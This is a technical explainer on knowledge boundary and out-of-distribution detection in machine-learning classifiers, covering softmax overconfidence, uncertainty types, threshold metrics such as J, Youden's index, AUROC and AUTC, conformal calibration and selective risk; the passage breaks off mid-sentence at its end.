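# Knowledge boundary detection: whether AI systems are uncertain on unfamiliar inputs and confident on familiar ones

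## What it means for a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge

Knowledge boundary detection is the task of telling whether an input resembles the data a machine-learning model was trained on. A model that does this well is uncertain on unfamiliar inputs and confident on familiar ones. The task matters wherever people act on a model's output without checking it. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model that recognises certain skin lesions but may receive a picture of a different skin condition, or of skin with no lesion. The doctor then needs a warning that the picture is unfamiliar to the model before reading its diagnosis.

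Most of the research concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that is shown an airplane. It can only answer "cat" or "dog", both of which are wrong, and it may well do so with high confidence.

### Why an airplane can get a confident label

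A neural-network classifier first computes one number per class, called a logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit for class k, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a photograph of a dog produces a logit of 4 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". The exponentials are about 54.6 and 2.7, so the probability of "dog" is 54.6/57.3, or 95%.

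Suppose the airplane produces logits of −7 for "dog" and −10 for "cat". Both are far lower, yet the probability of "dog" is again 95%, because with two classes only the difference between the logits matters. Dividing by the sum forces the probabilities of the known classes to add up to one, leaving no share for "neither". In effect, the 95% is the probability of "dog" given that the input is either a cat or a dog. This presumes that no classes exist beyond those in the data, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) calls the closed set assumption.

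A classifier trained on cats and dogs will rarely give an airplane probabilities near 50/50. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that the exponential function used to turn logits into probabilities grows so fast that small differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top digit got an average probability of 91%. Training doesn't prevent this, because it rewards any features that separate cats from dogs. If pointed shapes count towards "cat", an airplane's tail fin may count too.

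### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. An ID input counts as familiar even if the model has never seen it. For example, a new dog photograph from the same source as the training photographs is ID.

The airplane is an example of semantic shift because it belongs to a class that was missing from the training data. A cartoon of a dog is an example of covariate shift because it looks different from the training images, but "dog" is still the correct label. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines both shifts in terms of the input X and the label Y. Covariate shift changes the distribution of X but not the set of labels, while semantic shift changes the distribution of Y and, with it, the distribution of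 X.

Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a fox would be near-OOD and an airplane far-OOD, and near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect. Hendrycks and Gimpel found this with a model trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text. They scored each word by the probability the model gave its chosen label. By chance, a random newspaper word would score higher than a random word from another source 50% of the time. It scored higher than a word from a tweet 80% of the time, but higher than a word from a weblog, whose style is closer to newswire, only 61% of the time.

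What counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) is partly a matter of choice, and a detection rate means little until that choice is made. Valdenegro-Toro counts a dog breed missing from the training photographs as OOD. Under the main definition in Yang and colleagues, OOD inputs for most tasks must have labels that don't overlap with the training labels, so the classifier should label the new breed as a dog. They also offer a looser definition, which covers inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". This seems more useful in practice because it makes the designer's decision explicit. For example, a hospital may want its image classifier to reject anything unlike the training scans, even where a correct label exists.

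### Noise in the data and gaps in the model

A classifier's uncertainty can be aleatoric, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, or epistemic, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, distinguish the two by whether adding training data reduces the uncertainty. Suppose half of all viewers would call the animal in a blurred photograph a cat and half would call it a dog. Adding more photographs of that kind, labelled by the same viewers, leaves the uncertainty unchanged, so it is aleatoric. The uncertainty a classifier should have about an airplane, if it was trained on none, is epistemic, and it should fall once airplanes are in the training set.

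Epistemic uncertainty can be high even for inputs that are not OOD. Valdenegro-Toro describes a training set of 100 dogs and a single cat. Cats are familiar in the sense defined above, but the model has learned very little about them from one example.

The textbook distinction, that more information can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, also depends on what kind of input the model gets. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that reducibility depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. A second photograph with the lights on would settle what the animal at dusk was. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) similarly note that one way to interpret overlapping classes is that the input is missing some features. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only relative to a fixed kind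 of input, here one photograph from one camera.

### Why both halves of the requirement matter

To act on uncertainty, a system needs an uncertainty score and a threshold. The score u(x) is higher when the model is less certain about input x. A simple choice is one minus the largest softmax probability. The system flags the input if u(x) is above the threshold τ and accepts it otherwise. The detection rate is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags.

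The system needs a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate at the same threshold, because either is trivial to achieve alone. If τ is below every possible score, the system flags every input, so it catches every airplane but also refuses every cat and dog. If τ is above every possible score, it flags nothing, so it raises no false alarms but classifies every airplane as a cat or dog. Flagging 30% of inputs at random doesn't help either, since that catches 30% of the airplanes and refuses 30% of the cats and dogs.

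When unfamiliar inputs are rare, a system can have high accuracy without detecting any of them. If one photograph in a thousand shows an airplane, and airplanes are the only unfamiliar input, a system that flags nothing is right 99.9% of the time. A fair measure has to credit both flagging unfamiliar inputs and accepting familiar ones. One such measure is the joint probability that the system flags a random out-of-distribution input and accepts a random in-distribution input.

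With real scores, a threshold usually can't separate all familiar inputs from all unfamiliar ones. In the worked example above, the dog and the airplane both got a top probability of 95%, so both have a score of 0.05 and no threshold can separate them. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing, which is one of the easiest versions of the task. A random item of clothing had higher uncertainty than a random digit 97% of the time, but some clothing still had very low uncertainty and some malformed digits had high uncertainty.

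The threshold also has to be fixed before anyone knows what unfamiliar inputs will turn up, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticise common benchmark practice for ignoring this. They tested ODIN, a detector based on adjusted softmax probabilities, on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At the same threshold, which accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN missed about 4% of the images from one unfamiliar collection and 51% of those from another.

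### Tasks that are easy to confuse with this one

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can meet this standard and still be useless at spotting airplanes. Valdenegro-Toro gives the degenerate case of a classifier that is right 90% of the time and attaches 90% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every input the same score. Good calibration on cats and dogs also can't extend to airplanes. Every answer about an airplane is wrong, so a calibrated confidence would be zero, but the larger of two softmax probabilities is always at least one half. Good detection doesn't require calibration, either. Yang and colleagues note that ODIN's scores aim to widen the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs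 and may no longer be meaningful as confidences.

Outlier detection looks for unusual members of a complete collection. A hairless cat photographed from below might be an outlier among the training photographs, but it still belongs to the training distribution. Conversely, if someone uploads a thousand photos of airplanes and three of cats, an outlier detector working on that batch would treat the airplanes as normal because they are the majority, even though they are outside the training distribution.

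Detecting a model's own errors is closely related to detecting unfamiliar inputs, but Hendrycks and Gimpel treat them as separate problems with the same candidate solution. A classifier can be wrong on a familiar input, such as an ordinary dog it labels "cat", and right on an unfamiliar one, such as a cartoon dog it labels "dog". The two problems overlap under semantic shift, where the input belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on, so every answer is an error.

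It is also unclear whether a detector should flag the cartoon dog at all. Engineers want networks to generalise, which means getting the right answer despite the shift. Li and colleagues argue that this goal conflicts directly with detection, because networks are designed to keep their predictions the same when only the appearance changes, while a detector that relies on those predictions works only if they change. They also trained a network to be uncertain on a collection of unfamiliar images. It got better at detecting most kinds of semantic shift, but its accuracy on familiar classes in altered styles dropped by more than 10%. A high detection rate for covariate shift may therefore be undesirable.

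### The ambiguous but familiar image

These distinctions matter most for the animal at dusk. It comes from the training distribution, so the two-sided requirement is to accept it. A softmax-based score flags it because its softmax probabilities are close to 50/50, but accepts the airplane, which has a 95% probability for "dog".

Mukhoti and colleagues built a dataset to expose this problem. They added ambiguous digits, each with several plausible labels, to the usual set of handwritten digits, trained networks on the mixture, and used pictures of clothing as the OOD inputs. Their score was the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread. Entropy was high on the ambiguous digits, as a measure of ambiguity should be. On clothing, different networks trained on the same data could give the same picture a low, middling or high value. The researchers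 add that standard benchmarks often hide the problem because they contain few ambiguous images.

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) reports the same pattern across a wider set of scores. Softmax-based scores detected ambiguous images well, while scores based on an input's distance from the training data detected out-of-distribution images but not ambiguous ones.

Both of these experiments used ambiguous images made for the purpose, but the effect also seems to matter on ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes, that contain objects from more than one class. These images clearly belong to the training distribution. Softmax-type scores barely separated them from images of unseen classes, ranking the unseen-class image as more uncertain only about 60% of the time.

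### From the reject option to the softmax baseline

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is much older than deep learning. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to C. K. Chow in 1957, and Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out the best rejection rule and the tradeoff between errors and rejections. The rule can be reconstructed by assigning a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and λ to a rejection. If the most probable class has probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the system should reject whenever p is below 1 − λ. With λ = 0.2, it rejects whenever p is below 0.8.

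Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are right, and it handles the animal at dusk well. It doesn't help with the airplane, because no probabilities over "cat" and "dog" are right for it. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, which covers inputs too unlike the training examples, and they cite work on novelty rejection from 1985 onwards.

The modern form of the question dates from 2016, when Dario Amodei and colleagues called in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for systems that often perform well on a new distribution and also recognise when they are performing badly. One of their examples was a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does poorly on noisy ones but remains highly confident. Another was a cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap.

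A few months later Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed their baseline, which flags an input when its largest softmax probability is low. They found that these probabilities are misleading on their own, as the 91% on random noise shows, but still informative when compared across inputs. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, pictures of unfamiliar scenes got a fairly high average top probability of 72%, yet a random familiar image scored higher than a random scene 95% of the time. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and its baseline was still hard to beat five years later. Li and colleagues think the whole approach is misconceived, but they agree that such simple scores remain highly competitive.

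Outsiders rarely know what a language model's training data contained, so they can't sort inputs into in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Researchers instead draw the boundary between questions the model can answer correctly and questions it can't, and they want it to respond to the latter with some form of "I don't know".

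## The joint probability of flagging unfamiliar inputs and accepting familiar ones

Take the classifier trained on cats and dogs, fix its threshold τ, and draw one photograph of a pet and one of an airplane at random. The joint probability J(τ) is the chance that the system gets the pair right, by flagging the airplane and accepting the pet:

J(τ) = P(u(x_OOD) > τ and u(x_ID) ≤ τ)

If the two draws are independent, the probability of both events is the product of their separate probabilities. Write D(τ) for the detection rate and A(τ) for the acceptance rate, which is one minus the false alarm rate. Then

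J(τ) = D(τ) × A(τ)

A system that flags 80% of airplanes and accepts 90% of pets has a J of 0.72. Multiplying the two rates measured on test images gives an estimate of J. This estimate equals the share of all possible airplane-and-pet pairs from those images in which the system flags the airplane and accepts the pet.

Medical statisticians already use J(τ) to choose cut-offs for diagnostic tests, although research on out-of-distribution detection mostly reports other measures. Rota, Antolini and Valsecchi (2015), in *Optimal cut-point definition in biomarkers*, call it the concordance probability and define it as sensitivity (the share of diseased patients who test positive) times specificity (the share of healthy patients who test negative). They interpret it as the probability that the cut-off correctly classifies both a random diseased patient and a random healthy one. J(τ) is the same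 quantity with unfamiliar inputs in place of diseased patients and familiar inputs in place of healthy ones. Unal (2017), in *Defining an Optimal Cut-Point Value in ROC Analysis*, credits the criterion to Liu. Medical papers usually reserve the letter J for Youden's index, a different quantity defined below.

### What values J can take

J is 0 for a system that flags everything and for one that flags nothing, because one of the two rates is then zero.

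If a score has the same distribution on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, it carries no information, and the system flags the same fraction f of both. J is then f(1 − f). Flagging 30% of inputs at random gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the largest possible value is 0.25, at f = 1/2. A J above 0.25 therefore shows that the score carries some information, but an informative score can also have a J below 0.25. For example, a system that flags 20% of airplanes and no pets flags only unfamiliar inputs, but its J is 0.20.

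Whatever τ is, J is never above AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID input, with ties counting half. If the airplane's score is above τ and the pet's score is at or below τ, the airplane's score is higher than the pet's. So every pair that counts towards J also counts in full towards AUROC.

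The bound can also be shown geometrically. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. As Rota and colleagues point out, the product is the area of a rectangle with height D and width A. Its top left corner is the point on the curve at the current threshold. The rectangle fits under the curve because the curve never falls as the false alarm rate increases.

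Youden's index is the detection rate plus the acceptance rate minus one, and J is never below it. Subtracting one from the other gives

D × A − (D + A − 1) = (1 − D)(1 − A)

The right-hand side is the product of the two error rates, which can't be negative, so J is never lower than Youden's index. If a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and accepts 95% of familiar ones, J is 0.9025 and Youden's index is 0.90, so it hardly matters which one a paper reports. The gap matters for worse detectors. If both rates are 60%, J is 0.36 but Youden's index is only 0.20, which Rota and colleagues describe as poor. Youden's index is also 0 for any uninformative score, which makes low values easier to interpret than low values of J.

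Youden's index depends only on the sum of the detection and acceptance rates, whereas J is higher, for the same sum, when the two rates are closer together. A system that flags every airplane but accepts only half of the pets has a Youden's index of 0.50, and so does a system with both rates at 75%, but J is 0.50 for the first and 0.56 for the second. Favoring balance seems right because the requirement has two parts, flagging unfamiliar inputs and accepting familiar ones.

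Youden's index also gives a lower bound on J when the draws aren't independent. Suppose a tester pairs each dog photograph with a heavily altered copy of itself. An odd photograph may get a high score in both versions, so the product rule no longer holds. But the chance that at least one of the two decisions is wrong can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, so J is at least D + A − 1. J also can't exceed the smaller of D and A.

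### AUROC and J on the same detector

AUROC counts a pair as correct if any threshold would separate the two inputs correctly, even if that threshold differs from pair to pair. J counts the pair only if the threshold in use separates them. AUROC therefore measures how well the score would do if the threshold could be tailored to each pair, but a deployed system has only one threshold.

Suppose, for example, that the uncertainty scores of ID inputs follow N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of OOD inputs follow N(2,1). Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92. At threshold τ, the detection rate is Φ(2 − τ) and the acceptance rate is Φ(τ).

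| Threshold τ | Detection rate | Acceptance rate | J(τ) | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 1.645 | 63.9% | 95.0% | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 15.9% | 99.9% | 0.16 | 0.16 |

AUROC is 0.92 in every row, so the score ranks inputs equally well throughout. At τ = 3, however, J is lower than deciding by coin flip would give.

At a threshold of τ = 1, the system gets both decisions right for 70.8% of pairs and both wrong for 2.5%. In the remaining 26.7%, it flags both inputs or accepts both. Most of these pairs still count in favor of the system under AUROC, because the OOD input usually has the higher score, but a doctor who sees only the flags can't tell the two inputs apart.

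Many papers set the threshold so that it accepts 95% of ID inputs and then report FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts at that threshold. In the example this is the row with τ = 1.645, and FPR95 is 36%. Anyone who has this number can get J from it directly:

J = 0.95 × (1 − FPR95)

This gives 0.61 here, while the best achievable value is 0.71, at τ = 1. Rota and colleagues report that for two normal distributions with equal spread, the best cut-off is halfway between the means, whether one maximises the product or Youden's index. With other shapes, the two measures can give different best cut-offs. In one of the skewed distributions Unal lists, Youden's index is highest at a cut-off of 1.12 and the product at 1.35.

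The cut-off that maximises the product also seems easier to estimate from little data. Rota and colleagues simulated samples of 50 patients with a weakly informative test and estimated the best cut-off from each. The mean squared error was 0.13 when they maximised the product and 0.30 when they maximised Youden's index.

If missing an airplane is worse than refusing a pet, J needs weights. Li, Peng and colleagues (2018), in *Three optimal cut-point selection criteria based on sensitivity and specificity*, propose

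D^(2w) × A^(2(1 − w))

where w is between 0 and 1, and w = 1/2 gives the plain product. With w = 0.75, the best threshold in the example drops from 1 to about 0.58. The system then detects 92% of unfamiliar inputs but accepts only 72% of familiar ones.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a better score, and there is a theoretical limit to how good a score can be. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) treats detection as a test with these two kinds of error and applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that the best score is the likelihood ratio p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x). This ratio measures how much more probable the input is under the unfamiliar distribution than under the familiar one. No other score has a higher detection rate, or a higher J, at the same false alarm rate. But computing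 the ratio requires p_OOD, and the designer doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

"The probability that the system gets it right" can also refer to a single input drawn from the stream that the system receives in use. Let π be the share of OOD inputs in that stream. The probability of a correct decision is then

πD + (1 − π)A

Ordinary accuracy is a weighted average of the rate of flagging unfamiliar inputs and the rate of accepting familiar ones, so it depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. The joint probability, J, doesn't depend on this, because it always compares one input of each kind.

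Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD and the system in the two-Gaussian example uses the 95% threshold. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and the system flags 64 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 false alarms. Only 64 of the 559 flags are correct, or about 11%. If 10% of inputs were OOD, 59% of the flags would be correct, and if 50% were OOD, 93% would be. J is 0.61 in all three cases.

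So an operator can't tell from J alone how far to trust a flag. Accuracy is a poor guide to the threshold because it gives so little weight to rare inputs. In the 1% stream, accuracy is highest at a threshold of about 3.30, where the system detects only about 10% of the unfamiliar inputs and J is 0.10. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, an operator needs both J (or the two rates used to calculate it) and an estimate of π.

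False alarms can do further damage if a detector learns from its own flags. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) tested detectors that collect the inputs they flag as unfamiliar and compare new inputs with that collection. In the test streams, 1% of inputs were OOD, and these arrived in bursts. Between bursts a batch could be entirely familiar, but the detector still added the batch's highest-scoring inputs to the collection. Within a few batches, typically at least 90% of the collection was familiar. Familiar inputs close to the wrongly added ones then got higher scores, so the detector added more of them. AUROC fell in all 96 experimental settings, by as much as 0.41.

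### Setting the threshold from familiar data

Finding the threshold that maximises J requires examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but a designer usually has representative examples only of familiar ones. According to *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023), the common practice is to compute the threshold from the uncertainty scores of a fresh set of in-distribution inputs. The system then abstains on any input more uncertain than 95% of that set.

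Conformal calibration is a version of this practice with a proven limit on false alarms. The designer sets aside n in-distribution inputs that played no part in training and computes their uncertainty scores. For a new input x, the system counts how many of the n scores are at least as high as u(x) and computes

p(x) = (1 + count)/(n + 1)

The system flags x if p(x) is at most α, the false alarm rate the designer will tolerate. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.05, it flags x if at most four of those images score as high as x.

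If x comes from the same distribution as the 99 calibration images, and all 100 are independent, then by symmetry x is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The probability that it is in the top five is therefore 5%. Ties can only make false alarms rarer. This proof doesn't depend on the network or the shape of the score distribution, so the method works with any score.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) stress that this guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. The true false alarm rate for any one set may be higher or lower than α, and across sets it follows a known Beta distribution. They checked this with 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each, drawn from more than 530,000 spare images of house numbers. With a 10% target, the actual false alarm rates scattered around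 10% as the theory predicts.

With few calibration images, the true false alarm rate varies widely between calibration sets. For 99 images and a 5% target, the Beta distribution implies that the true rate is above 5% for about 44% of calibration sets. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) proposes searching for a stricter cut-off on p(x), so that the false alarm rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. With 99 images, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the system should flag x only if p(x) is at most 0.02. A stricter cut-off also detects fewer unfamiliar inputs. In the two-Gaussian example, lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 2% reduces the detection rate from 64% to 48%.

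Sampling error affects published AUROC values too. Novello and colleagues corrected a standard benchmark's results so that, with 99% confidence, the results don't understate false alarms. The corrected AUROC was usually 1 to 2 percentage points lower. For example, the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10 with near-OOD images went from 87.7% to 86.6%. The correction is modest, but it is larger than the fraction of a point by which the best methods on such benchmarks often lead.

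The conformal guarantee doesn't ensure that the system detects any out-of-distribution inputs, because its proof doesn't involve them. If u(x) were a random number between 0 and 1, the guarantee would still hold, but the system would flag 5% of pets and 5% of airplanes, and J would be 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which sets a conformal threshold for robots, states that its guarantee "applies only to in-distribution data". *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for batches of tabular data and notes that power, the probability of detecting a real shift, depends on how well the score separates the two distributions. For near-OOD shifts, its theoretical lower bound on power can be useless even where the detector works in practice.

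The guarantee on false alarms holds only if the familiar inputs in use resemble the calibration inputs. When Balachandran set thresholds on training data to target a 10% false alarm rate, the rate on familiar test data averaged 19.4%. When he instead calibrated on held-out familiar data from the test distribution, it was 10.0%. Such data may not be available before deployment, and the familiar inputs may change over time.

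Balachandran also proves a limit on how well recalibrating on unlabelled inputs from deployment can fix this. Suppose 5% of the stream is OOD, and these inputs look exactly like the most uncertain 10% of familiar inputs. Together they make up 5% + (10% × 95%) = 14.5% of the stream. A second stream could have the same mix of scores but contain only familiar inputs, if those inputs have drifted so that more of them are uncertain. To keep false alarms at 10% in the second stream, a rule can flag at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the uncertain group. The unlabelled data are the same in both streams, so the rule must behave the same way in both and can detect at most 69% of the OOD inputs in the first. With no drift and a correctly set threshold, it could have detected all of them at the same 10% false alarm rate.

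This is a worst case, but Balachandran's method for recalibrating without labels shows a similar trade-off. It kept false alarms within the target in all 1,695 test runs affected by drift, but its median detection rate was 67% of what an ideally calibrated threshold would have achieved.

### Averaging over every threshold

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that a detector should work across a wide range of thresholds. AUROC doesn't measure how wide that range is. It can be 100% even when the highest familiar score is just below the lowest unfamiliar one, and a slightly misplaced threshold could then cause many errors.

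Their metric is the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), and it requires scores between 0 and 1. They plot the share of ID inputs that the system flags against the threshold and call the area under this curve AUFPR. They do the same for the share of OOD inputs that it misses and call that area AUFNR. AUTC is the average of the two areas:

AUTC = (AUFPR + AUFNR)/2

A lower AUTC is better. A perfect detector that gives every ID input a score of 0 and every OOD input a score of 1 has an AUTC of 0, and an uninformative detector has an AUTC of 0.5.

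The formula reduces to something much simpler. For any score between 0 and 1, the area under the curve P(u > τ) is the mean of the score. AUFPR is therefore the mean ID score, and AUFNR is one minus the mean OOD score. This gives

AUTC = (1 − (mean OOD score − mean ID score))/2

AUTC therefore depends only on the distance between two averages, even though it is built from threshold curves. It also restates Youden's index. At each threshold, the two error rates add up to one minus Youden's index, so AUTC is half the difference between one and the average index over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

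Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested the metric on real networks by comparing the ODIN detector described earlier with SNGP, whose network is designed to reflect distances between inputs. Both networks had learned CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images came from TinyImageNet (small photographs of many objects), LSUN (scenes) and SVHN (house numbers). The researchers tried one threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images and another that balanced the two error rates on CIFAR-100, a separate set of unfamiliar images. The values of J in the table come from multiplying their published rates.

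| Detector | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | AUTC | J at the 95% threshold | J at the CIFAR-100 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | TinyImageNet | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| ODIN | LSUN | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ODIN | SVHN | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| SNGP | TinyImageNet | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| SNGP | LSUN | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| SNGP | SVHN | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

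A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at a particular threshold. On house numbers, ODIN's AUROC is 0.90, but at the 95% threshold it flags the unfamiliar image and accepts the familiar one in fewer than half of the pairs. No single threshold is best for all three collections. The CIFAR-100 threshold raises J on house numbers to 0.67, but J falls on the other two collections and ODIN flags about 20% of familiar images.

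For each detector, AUTC was worst on the collection where the choice of threshold mattered most. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that switching thresholds changed the share of missed images most on house numbers for ODIN and on TinyImageNet for SNGP.

Comparisons between detectors are less convincing. ODIN on TinyImageNet and SNGP on house numbers have almost the same J at the 95% threshold, but their AUTC values are 0.34 and 0.18, mainly because ODIN gives familiar images an average score of 0.45 and SNGP gives them 0.03. A high average score does no harm if the designer sets the threshold from familiar data, because the threshold rises with the scores.

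A detector with a lower maximum J can still have a better AUTC. Suppose one detector gives every familiar input a score of 0.49 and every unfamiliar input 0.51. A threshold set at the highest familiar score gives a J of 1, but the AUTC is 0.49, almost the value for an uninformative score. Another detector gives 80% of familiar inputs a score of 0 and the other 20% a score of 1, and does the reverse for unfamiliar inputs. Its AUTC is much better, at 0.20, even though it gets a fifth of each kind wrong and its J can't exceed 0.64.

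Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that stretching or squeezing the scores changes AUTC. They also note that AUTC weights the two errors equally and rewards scores near 0 and 1, which may be undesirable if the score is supposed to be a calibrated probability that the input is OOD. They recommend also reporting the error rates at a single threshold, chosen without looking at the final test collections and used for all of them. That recommendation seems more useful than AUTC itself. A single threshold fixes the acceptance rate for familiar inputs, so J for a mixture of unfamiliar collections is the weighted average of the separate values. For an equal mixture of the three collections at the 95% threshold, J is 0.74 for ODIN and 0.87 for SNGP.

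### Papers disagree about which class is "positive"

Readers who use error rates from published tables need to check which class each paper treats as positive. Novello and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so a false positive is a familiar input that the system flags. Their "FPR at 95% TPR" is the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of OOD inputs. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) treats ID inputs as positive, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the system accepts. There, "FPR at 95% TPR" is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, which is how FPR95 is used above. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in the literature, along with papers that don't state which one they use.

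In the two-Gaussian example, both versions equal 36% because the two distributions have the same spread. If the OOD scores had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the system would accept 43% of OOD inputs at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. To catch 95% of OOD inputs, it would have to flag 90% of ID inputs. A paper could report either 43% or 90% for this detector under the same metric name. The area under the precision–recall curve, another common metric, also depends on which class is treated as positive. J is unaffected because swapping the classes only swaps the two factors in the product. AUROC also stays the same, as long as the direction of the score is reversed too.

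## Counting wrong answers on the inputs a model accepts

Suppose a classifier flags every airplane and accepts every cat and dog, but mislabels one pet in five. Its joint probability J is still 1, the maximum, because J depends on which images the system accepts, not on how it labels them. AUROC doesn't measure label accuracy either. In the skin-lesion example, the detector could have a perfect J while one in five diagnoses was wrong.

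Two more quantities fill this gap. Selective risk is the error rate on the in-distribution (ID) inputs that the system accepts. Coverage is the share of ID inputs that it accepts, which is the same as the acceptance rate in J. Suppose the classifier mislabels 200 of 1,000 pets. If the system accepts all 1,000, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 20%. If it instead refuses the 300 pets it is least certain about, and would have mislabelled 150 of them, it accepts 700 and gets 50 wrong. Coverage is then 70% and selective risk is about 7%.

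J meanwhile falls from 1 to 0.70, even though the system gives 50 wrong answers instead of 200. Whether the system has improved depends on the consequences of a refusal. If a person has to look at every refused photograph, avoiding 150 mistakes requires 300 extra checks.

### The OSCR curve

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, proposed a curve that brings the label into the picture. Its vertical axis is the correct classification rate (CCR), the share of all ID inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly:

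CCR = coverage × (1 − selective risk)

The horizontal axis of the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that the system wrongly accepts. When the system accepts every input, the curve's height is the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

Multiplying CCR by the detection rate gives a version of J that accounts for whether labels are correct. It is the probability that the system flags a random OOD input and labels a random ID input correctly. In the pet example it falls from 0.80 to 0.65, because a refused pet counts the same as a mislabelled one. Even this version therefore gives no credit for refusing a pet the system would have mislabelled, so selective risk has to be reported separately.

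The curve is most informative at its strict end. Dhamija and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it with characters from the Devanagari script. When the threshold let through 10% of the unfamiliar characters, the network accepted and correctly labelled 90% of the digits. This fell to 8% when the threshold let through 1% of the characters, and to zero at 0.1%. They trained another network with handwritten letters as examples to reject, and it accepted and correctly labelled 98%, 97% and 91% of the digits at the same three settings.

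Most applications can tolerate very few wrongly accepted inputs, so *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) recommends a logarithmic horizontal axis. It also notes that some methods give so many inputs the maximum confidence of 1 that no threshold can reach the low end of that axis.

Researchers often rank methods by the area under the curve. According to *OpenAUC* (2022), earlier work estimated this area with histograms. If no scores are tied, the area is the probability that a random ID input gets the right label and a lower uncertainty score than a random OOD input. *GHOST* (2025) warns that the area, like AUROC, combines all thresholds. Its alternative is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold where CCR is 95% of the classifier's full accuracy.

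### The best separator can let through the most mistakes

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, built an artificial example to show how far the usual metrics can disagree. The inputs are points on a line. Three overlapping classes are familiar, and a quarter of all inputs come from an unfamiliar cluster. Because the distributions are known, the best possible classifier can be computed exactly, and every detector in the comparison uses it. The detectors differ only in their uncertainty score, which they build from two ingredients:

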